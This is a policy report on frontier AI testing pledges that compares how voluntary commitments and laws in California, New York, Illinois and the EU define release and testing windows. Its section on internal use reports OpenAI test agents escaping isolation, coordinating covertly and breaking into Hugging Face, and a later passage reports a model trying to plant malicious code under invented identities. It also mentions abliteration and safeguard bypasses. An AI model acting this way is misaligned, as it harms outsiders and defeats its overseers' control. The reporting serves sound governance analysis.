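# Frontier AI testing pledges: what counts as release and how long testing must last before it

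## How a model reaches users and what a testing pledge must specify

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have made a series of voluntary pledges to test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Developers usually open a new model to one group after another over weeks or months, and most pledges do not specify which of these stages counts as release.

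Suppose that Country A and Country B each promise 30 days of testing before release. A developer plans to give its new model to a few dozen business customers on 1 May and to everyone else on 1 June. Country A treats 1 May as the release, so its testers get the model on 1 April. Country B treats 1 June as the release, so its testers get the model on 2 May, a day after the first customers. Each team needs ten days to discover that the model will write working attack code on request. Both countries keep their promise, but Country A's testers find this out on 11 April, almost three weeks before the first customers get the model, and Country B's find out on 12 May, when those customers have had it for eleven days.

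The *release event* is the step before which a pledge requires testing. The *testing window* is the period before that step when testers have access to the model. Country A and Country B have windows of equal length but different release events.

### From training to general availability

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these weights over weeks or months, using enormous amounts of text, code and images, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints. Later training uses example answers and rewards for good outputs to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This produces more checkpoints, and the one the developer finally sells may not exist yet when testing starts.

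Many developers keep the weights on computers they control. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets outside software send requests and receive answers. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close an account or switch the model off.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Safeguards | Can the developer withdraw access? |
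|---|---|---|---|
| Training and later training | The training team | Security of the developer's own systems; refusals incomplete | Yes |
| Internal use | Employees and the developer's own automated systems | Internal rules, sometimes looser than those for customers | Yes |
| Access for external evaluators | Testers at a government institute or independent research group | Varies; testers may want the filters off, to see what the model can do without them | Yes |
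| Limited preview | Chosen outside users | Contract terms, filters, monitoring | Yes, user by user |
| Staged rollout | A growing share of users | Product safeguards, which the developer can adjust between steps | Yes; the developer can pause or reverse the rollout |
| General availability | Any customer, through an app or API | Product safeguards at full scale | Yes, at a cost to everyone who has built on the model |
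| Weight publication | Anyone who downloads the weights | Only what training has put into the weights, and users can remove it | No |

The order of the stages varies. A developer may skip the preview, give evaluators access during the preview, or publish the weights on the first day. Internal use often overlaps with later training.

The sharpest change comes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Access to a model on the developer's computers can end abruptly, as it did when the Trump administration cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable. Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* describes the alarm this caused among AI thinkers outside the United States. No government could do the same to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Publication also weakens safeguards, because the developer's filters stay on its own computers and anyone with the weights can train the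 model to stop refusing requests. The leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government's copy, Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. In it, the developers acknowledged the risk that safeguards could be removed and mentioned "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing.

Concern has also moved to the time before any outsider has the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use the models internally. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks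 now emerge during development itself. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training. If a pledge counts its testing period back from the first outside customer, internal use can begin without an outside test, however long that period is.

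### The parts of a testing clause

A testing clause should let any two readers work out the same dates. To do that, it needs to state the release event, the number of days, and whether that number is a minimum or a maximum. A minimum window of "at least 30 days" guarantees testers a month, while a maximum window of "up to 30 days" limits what they may ask for and would allow a window of two days.

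The clause should also specify which checkpoint testers receive and which safeguards surround it. Otherwise, a developer could give testers an early checkpoint, train the model for another month and sell a version that no tester has seen.

Testers may be the developer's own staff, a government institute or an independent group, and what they can find depends on the access the developer gives them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected independent testers to need structured access (controlled use of the model without a copy of it) and perhaps the weights.

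Finally, a pledge must specify what follows from the test results. In Belfield's scheme, a regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards around the model or further training, and could eventually decide whether to authorise deployment. If a clause attaches no consequence to the results, the developer may launch as soon as a 30-day testing period ends, whatever the testers found.

This section covers which event counts as release, how many days testing must last before it, and which version of the model must be tested. It discusses testers and consequences only where they change what the testing period means.

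A proposal from November 2026 shows how tightly the three depend on one another. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a fixed wait before a developer may use a new model internally. The post separates the choices of how long the wait lasts, what it blocks (outside use, internal use or the training of later checkpoints) and which checkpoint starts the clock. In annawang's preferred version, the developer files a hash of the checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so an altered checkpoint would have a different one. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days has passed.

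That wording specifies the event, the number of days and the model version. If only the version changed, so that the clock started at the model's first checkpoint, the rule would lose most of its effect. With a 30-day wait and 60 days of further training, the wait would end a month before the final checkpoint existed.

### The timing words in the early pledges

Later texts, such as the United States order of June 2026, have their own testing clauses, but the pledges of 2023 and 2024 set the vocabulary.

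In July 2023 seven AI companies made the voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) records that eight more followed in September. The July document describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but the companies specifically committed to red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quoted a shorter summary at the time that describes security testing of AI systems "before their release".

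The commitments refer to "public" release, and a preview for fifty invited companies is arguably not public, so a developer could run one without any testing and still claim to have kept its word. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. An update that made a model no stronger than its predecessor was not covered. The companies did not specify how many days testing would last or which version of a model testers should get. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the commitments also do not mention open-sourcing models or principles for deciding on a release.

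That November, leaders of governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments' tests of frontier models should take place "before and after those models are deployed". The statement doesn't specify how long testing should last, so one day before deployment and one day after would satisfy that wording. It refers to the "next generation" of models, but in an account of the meeting to the UK Parliament, a British minister said companies had agreed to independent testing of "the next iteration of their models". A generation usually means a major new model, while an iteration could be a modest update, so the two accounts differ on which models the companies had offered, and neither phrase specifies a checkpoint.

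Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The chair's statement gives no date or event from which to count, so it is impossible to tell from it whether the three were late.

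Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training", according to the archive copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This is the widest of the three promises because it covers training, though "as appropriate" leaves that part to the company's judgment. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploying", which legislators have since defined in their own ways. Again, the promise doesn't specify how many days testing must last or which version must be tested. The companies' own safety policies are similarly loose about timing. They typically place evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*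 (2025) by the evaluation group METR.

The drafters had some reason to be vague. The White House text describes model evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still reports a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. That is a fair argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a pledge, and perhaps against setting one number of days for every model, but a weak one for leaving the release event undefined, because drafters can specify whether access for the first outside customer counts as release without a settled science of evaluation.

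### The British proposal for a compact

The wording has become more pressing because governments now want to line their commitments up with one another. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The plan, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has four guardrails:

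- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

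The guardrail on independent experts is the one that needs a testing clause. As written, Country A and Country B from the example above could both sign up to it without changing what they do, even though one checks models before any customer has them and the other checks models already on sale. The Paris signatories had run into the same difficulty three weeks earlier. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that others could compare them, but the developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and did not specify a release event, number of days or version. Even in a shared format, findings are hard to compare if one set describes an unfinished checkpoint and another describes the product on sale.

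Britain has little to rely on except the wording of developers' testing pledges. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the AI Security Institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Other governments can discourage companies from cooperating. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported in October that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, and had then reversed the decision. A British statute could strengthen the institute's legal position, but the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement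 on AI regulation* (2026).

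## Choosing the event that counts as release

Companies could sign the early pledges without agreeing on what "release" meant, because nobody could fine them for interpreting it loosely. A law with penalties needs a definition, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have one. The three states tie a developer's duties to the moment it gives a model to an outsider, and the EU ties them to the moment the developer first supplies the model on the European market. None of the four uses general availability as the trigger.

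### "Deploy" in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines deploying as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying ...". The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not mention payment or the public, so giving one company a trial account is enough. A preview for fifty invited companies, which arguably is not a release under the White House commitments, would normally count as deployment under the California law. So would publishing a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can copy and modify the model.

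The definition does not cover the developer's own use of its model, and it is unclear whether it covers use by related companies. The act defines "affiliate" but not "third party", so a developer could argue that its parent or sister company is not a third party.

The one exception is access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", which does not count as deployment. Without some exception of this kind, a developer that gave its model to a government institute for testing would be deploying it.

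The scope of the exception is less clear. Suppose a developer gives a bank free access to a model in March, three months before general availability. The bank uses the model to look for faults in its payment software and fills in a weekly feedback form. The developer's public report on the model is due in March if this counts as deployment, but not until June if the exception applies.

The bank's preview is better read as a deployment, with the exception covering a security firm whose job is to attack the model. The bank is checking its own software, which is "use" in the ordinary sense, and the word "primary" makes it hard to treat a weekly form as the main point of the arrangement. Developers also collect feedback on almost everything they sell, so if a feedback form were enough, hardly any release would count as deployment. The developer can still argue for the exception, because the act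 does not specify whose purpose counts, and the natural reading is the purpose of whoever provides the access. The act also does not define "evaluating", which might include testing how useful customers find the product as well as testing for dangerous abilities.

Some cases fall between the two. A software company might get access to a model for two weeks, work through the developer's list of tasks, and then lose access. That looks like evaluation, even if the company hopes to become a customer. It would look much less like evaluation if the company were already relying on the model's answers in its business.

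New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill defines "deploy" the same way as California's law, with the same exception (New York State Senate, 2026).

New York had first chosen an earlier event. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the governor signed that December, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model or to make a frontier model foreseeably available" to outsiders, so an engineer who asked the model to tidy up the company's billing software would have deployed it. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. Because the development exception covered only "the frontier model", using a model to build its successor would arguably have counted as deployment.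 The act required developers to have a written safety protocol before deploying a model and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators repealed these provisions in 2026, before they took effect, and New York's definition no longer includes internal use.

Illinois, by contrast, slightly widened the exception. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, access mainly for "researching" the model is not deployment either. A developer could therefore let a university laboratory study how its model persuades people without this counting as deployment under Illinois law, while in California it would have to argue that the study is a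 form of evaluation. The research has to be about the model, so the exception should not cover a drug company that uses a preview to look for new molecules, although developers could try to label such use as research.

Illinois also requires a filing much earlier, at the development stage. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company and its owners and does not cover testing of the model.

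These differences are small enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. In practice, a company in all three states has to identify when an outsider first gets the model for a purpose other than building, testing or (in Illinois) studying it.

### "Placing on the market" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines its event in two steps. Placing a model on the market is "the first making available" of it on the Union market. Making available means supplying it there "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) gave nine examples. A model is on the market when, for the first time in the EU, a developer

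- offers it in a software library or package;
- offers it through an API;
- uploads it to a public catalogue or repository for download;
- supplies it as a physical copy;
- offers it through a cloud computing service;
- copies it onto a customer's own servers;
- puts it into a chatbot on a website;
- puts it into a mobile app in an app store; or
- uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

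The list does not mention previews, betas or trials, but a free one probably still counts. Payment makes no difference under the Act, and a company that lets potential customers try its product is engaged in a commercial activity by any ordinary standard. The number of customers doesn't seem to matter either. The example about a customer's own servers involves only one customer, and elsewhere in the guidelines a developer places its model on the market by making it available to a single company that will build on it. A university that shared a model with other universities for free would have a better case for falling outside the definition.

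A developer could still dispute this. The two definitions have no exception for evaluation like California's, so there is no agreed line between testers and customers. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment in line with the Blue Guide, the European Commission's general manual on product rules. They are also not binding, and the Commission explains in its answers to common questions that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

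A larger gap is geographical, because a model could be in commercial use outside the EU for months before European duties begin. A developer could run a preview for forty American companies in March without placing the model on the EU market. If one of them built the model into a product and sold it in France in April, the model would count as placed on the EU market then. Even so, if the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the American company would be responsible as the model's provider instead of the developer.

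### Reporting by the event and testing before it

A definition of release sets when a testing window ends. The duty attached to that definition determines whether there is a window at all, and most duties in these laws concern documents.

In California a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so no time has to pass between the report and the release. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates) must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This requirement assumes that the developer has done some assessment, but the act implies no minimum number of days for it, and a developer may report that no outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have the same rule on timing.

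The EU has more dates, most of them in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the Act. Take a developer that plans to place a model on the EU market on Monday 1 March 2027:

- It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass a set amount of computing, which may be months earlier. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out that this can happen before training is complete.
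- It must settle its safety framework, the document that describes how it handles serious risks, by 15 February at the latest. An early notification to the Commission can bring that date forward.
- It must complete a full risk assessment of the model before 1 March. The Code does not specify how long this should take.
- It must give the EU's AI Office its report on the model "by the time" the model goes on the market.

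Measure 7.7 of the Code allows a developer to delay sending the report by up to 15 business days, until 22 March in this example, if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The detailed evaluation results belong to a different part of the report, so they can arrive three weeks after customers have the model. The delay applies only to sending the report, because the developer has also committed to creating it before the model goes on the market.

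Unlike the American definitions, the Code requires testing before release, but it doesn't say how long the testing must last. It does set a deadline for the company's framework, which must be final two weeks before release. The framework describes the company's procedures rather than what a particular model can do, so it is a misreading to quote the two weeks as Europe's testing window.

A government that borrows one of these definitions for a testing pledge will therefore have to add the window itself.

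### The first outside user or general availability

The main argument for an early event is that a single user can misuse a model, so testing should be finished before the first outside user gets access. An early event is also easier to verify, because a contract with the first customer or a record of the first outside request shows the date, whether the developer calls the arrangement a beta or a launch.

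Developers can reply that a small preview is itself a safety measure. This is supported by the EU's Code, whose examples of safety mitigations include limiting API access to vetted users and widening access gradually based on monitoring. Suppose testing must last 30 days and the preview lasts a month. If general availability counts as release, the two can run at the same time and the preview adds no delay. If the start of the preview counts, testing must finish first, so the preview delays general availability by a month. A developer in a hurry could avoid that delay by dropping the preview and opening the model to everyone.

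This is a real drawback, but an exception like California's removes part of it by letting vetted outsiders use the model during the window if their job is to find faults. The developer still loses a month of ordinary commercial use before the results are in, which is the use the pledge is meant to prevent.

The main argument for counting general availability as release is that tests done just before it are better. By then the product is closer to its final form, its filters are in place, and testers can learn from what went wrong in the preview. Many more people can also use the model after general availability, so a fault does more damage. A government with few testers might reasonably save them for models that are about to reach millions of people.

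But the developer decides when general availability begins. It can keep a model in preview for half a year and add customers every week without having to test the model until it changes the label. If it withdraws the model before opening it to everyone, it never has to test it. Better information later is a good reason to test a second time. If a pledge uses a single release event, first access by an outside user who is not an evaluator is the stronger choice, and it is close to what the American laws already use.

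### Internal use as the release event

The developer's own use of the model is an even earlier event that could count as release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that many governance frameworks use terms such as "placing on the market" for outside users and "putting into effect" or "otherwise deploying" for internal use, so anyone comparing laws by searching for only one term can miss part of a rule.

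Current laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report on internal use of their models, but do not make them wait before starting it. A large developer in California must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York and Illinois impose similar duties, but the state agency must agree to any different schedule. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the California and New York laws do not define "extensively".

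EU law is less certain. The ninth example on the Commission's list would cover a model that screens job applicants in Spain, because it affects their rights, but probably not one that only helps researchers train the next model. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as applying more broadly when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments both ways and calls the question open.

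Kwon and Casper make a good case that internal use deserves separate attention. Companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had reported that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders see none of this unless the company tells them, whereas users, journalists and researchers soon start looking for faults in a public model. An internal model that helps build the next one also affects products that customers will use later.

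The best-known evidence for regulating this stage is from July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

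SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identified one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's latest publicly available model. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. But the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling it "an even more capable pre-release model" earlier, in July. The difference between these descriptions matters for a testing pledge because a pre-release model eventually reaches the release event, and testers get it before then. If the developer never plans to release a model, the pledge may never cover it, whether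 the event is the first outside user or general availability.

The break-in shows that a model can harm outsiders before any outsider has access to it. It is weaker evidence for requiring the testing period to come before internal use, because the agents were not doing the company's ordinary work. The OpenAI (2026) technical report describes the exercise as routine testing of the models' cyber capabilities. Rules on internal use tend to exempt such testing. New York's original definition explicitly exempted evaluation, and annawang's proposed wait before internal use allows safety testing from the first day. A rule requiring 30 days of testing before staff could use a model would have called for this kind of exercise.

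Stricter test conditions would have been more relevant, since the agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. An assessment during training might also have helped. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed activity of this kind in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. By 11 July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's later proposal for safety documentation before a developer continues a frontier training run would apply during training, well before any release.

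Internal use is also hard to date. Researchers try out unfinished models every day, and Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems can change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect. A drafter could partly solve this by choosing the first day staff use the model for anything other than building or testing it, roughly as New York's first text did. Outsiders would still need access to company records to check the date. A long wait could also reduce safety by keeping a new model away from staff who would use it to find faults in other systems.

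These difficulties are a reason to give internal use a separate duty, with its own trigger and records, and to count the testing window in a release pledge back from the date the first outside user gets access. A pledge that covers only release should explicitly exclude internal use. Otherwise readers may take "tested before release" to mean that someone tested the model before it could do any harm.

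### The definitions against the stages of release

In the table, "yes" means that a stage triggers the definition if no earlier stage has already done so.

| Stage | California, and New York from January 2027 | Illinois from January 2027 | New York as first signed (repealed) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and later training | No | No | No | No, though the duty to notify the Commission may already apply |
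| Internal use | No | No | Yes, except for developing or testing the model, evaluating other frontier models, or legal compliance | Only if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU |
| Access for external evaluators | No | No; outsiders who research the model are exempt too | No | Probably not, but the definition has no express exception |
| Limited preview | Yes, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Yes, unless the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate the model | Yes, with exceptions for developing and evaluating | Probably yes if a customer is in the EU, even if the preview is free |
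| Staged rollout | Yes, at the first step | Yes, at the first step | Yes, at the first step | Yes, at the first step that includes the EU |
| General availability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it includes the EU |
| Weight publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if commercial and available in the EU |

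## Handling limited previews, staged rollouts and published weights

California, New York and Illinois count most previews as deployment. Voluntary pledges rarely mention previews, so developers can decide whether one counts as deployment. In 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. In 2026 Anthropic gave only about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. A pledge can easily cover one of these launches but not the other.

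### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days it had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual document on such tests, after collecting feedback and launching a production version. This account comes from an August 2025 article in TIME.

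The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", though *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, describes it as essentially the same model. On 28 April Google published a 17-page update reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The update mentioned outside testers without naming them.

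Google took longer still to say whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says a spokesperson did not answer that question in April. In August the company told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not free Google from its obligations. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the British institute. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google had already called the accusation "inaccurate" in April.

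Google may well have kept its promise on testing. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google says it ran its own tests before 25 March. They promised to consider results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so giving the institute the model late was not necessarily a breach. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google hadn't finished testing when it launched the model. He also suggested that Google might now be withholding results until it had released a model to all its users, and outsiders had no way to tell which explanation was right.

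The complaint about openness is stronger than the one about testing. The signatories had also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks, and Google did not say for five months whether the British institute had taken part. PauseAI also distinguishes the two complaints, accusing Google of violating the "spirit" of the testing commitment but of "explicitly" violating the one on outside involvement. But the commitments set no deadline for explaining outsiders' involvement.

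The "experimental" label matters because the Seoul text does not define "deploying". Doshi describes an experimental launch as a limited trial that comes before the real one. That description would reasonably fit a trial with a few hundred users, but not a launch to hundreds of millions.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Under that definition, a pledge to give the institute 30 days of testing before deployment would have required Google to hand over the model by 23 February. If release had instead meant the launch of the final version, which Google was still promising in mid-April, the institute could have received the model after the public did and its testing would still have counted as "before release".

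### Claude Mythos and access by invitation

Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview would have fallen outside the parliamentarians' definition. The company decided not to offer the model to the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The table lists who could use this model and its successors during 2026.

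| Date | Access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin widespread use of an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations can use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces 150 more organisations, for a total of about 200 |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a newer model with extra safeguards, opens to the public; vetted partners get Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted |
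| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government directive |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with further safeguards |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 opens to the public; Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted partners |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 opens to the public; organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The June expansion reached power, healthcare and communications organisations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

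Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before the first partners used it. According to the system card, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, the company held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. Outside groups, including government organisations, then examined the model's capacity for cyberattacks, its potential to escape human control or manipulate people, and the help it might give with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

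Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute does not say when it received the model, so readers can't tell from its report how much testing came before 7 April.

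Mythos Preview never reached the public. Anthropic said in April that it would not make this version generally available, according to Tech Brew (2026), and the public got a newer model in June. A pledge to test before general availability, or before a model becomes "publicly accessible", would therefore not have required Anthropic to test Mythos Preview, even though about 200 organisations had access to it. Anthropic published a full system card anyway, but other developers may not do the same.

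OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also had a restricted stage. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) says that a government-mandated preview of their capabilities preceded the wider launch in July. "Preview" could mean that only government testers used the models, which would be access for external evaluators, or that customers used them for their own work, which would be a limited preview. This ambiguity is a good reason for a pledge to define the stage by who uses the model and for what.

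### What a preview can reveal and whom it can harm

A small launch can be a safety measure, as the EU's Code recognises, because it exposes fewer people to a fault and lets the developer correct it before more people use the model. A long testing period would also have delayed the work of Project Glasswing, whose partners were looking for flaws in important software so they could repair them before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of these flaws.

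The nine weeks between this preview and Fable 5 also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards for a public version. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, attributed the June launch to greater confidence in those safeguards.

However, a preview mainly tests the version its users have. Glasswing's participants were using the model for cybersecurity work, which many of Fable 5's new safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic had tested those safeguards by attacking them before the launch. Amazon researchers still used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack, which led to the US directive three days after the model went on sale. Anthropic replied that other models, including its own older one, could have found the same flaw. Whoever was right about the danger, the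 preview had not established how well the public safeguards would work, so it could not replace a test of the public product.

A preview can also reach people the developer never invited. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, members of a Discord group gained access to Mythos Preview. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was located, according to Fortune (2026). The group did not use the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the news broke about two weeks later. Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. If a developer relies on restricting access to make a dangerous model safe enough to share, testers should check those restrictions before the preview begins.

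Invited users also face risks. Anthropic held its 24-hour review partly because it feared the model might damage its internal infrastructure. A bank or power company that lets the same model work on its code has similar reasons to want the model tested first. Its customers may rely on that code to protect their data, but they have no say in the preview.

Giving a model to evaluators also carries risks, though most of the legal definitions of release exempt it. In the British institute's tests in the summer of 2026, models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. The institute had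 deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards, so the figures do not show how often customers would see such behaviour. They do suggest that a pledge that exempts evaluators from its definition of release should require secure test conditions.

### Tests for telling a preview from a release

A drafter who does not want to discourage previews needs a way to tell which ones deserve lighter treatment. The Gemini and Mythos launches show that some possible tests work much better than others.

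Counting only **paid access** as release would give the wrong answer in both cases. It would include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was for fifty organisations, and exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered free to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), though it promised up to $100 million in credits.

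**The number of users** is easier to defend, but the drafter has to decide what to count. An organisation may have ten employees or a hundred thousand, so a limit on individual accounts is tighter than one on organisations. With either limit, a preview that grows past the ceiling no longer counts as limited. Under a ceiling of 100 organisations, Mythos Preview would have begun as a limited preview in April and stopped being one when Anthropic expanded access in June. The weakness is that even a small group can do a lot of damage with a dangerous enough model.

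User numbers are a particularly poor test of whether a staged rollout counts as a release, because developers usually describe its steps as percentages. One per cent of a service with 500 million users is five million people, and if the developer picks them at random, it will know nothing about their intentions. A gradual rollout helps the developer notice faults and pause, but its first step should count as a full release.

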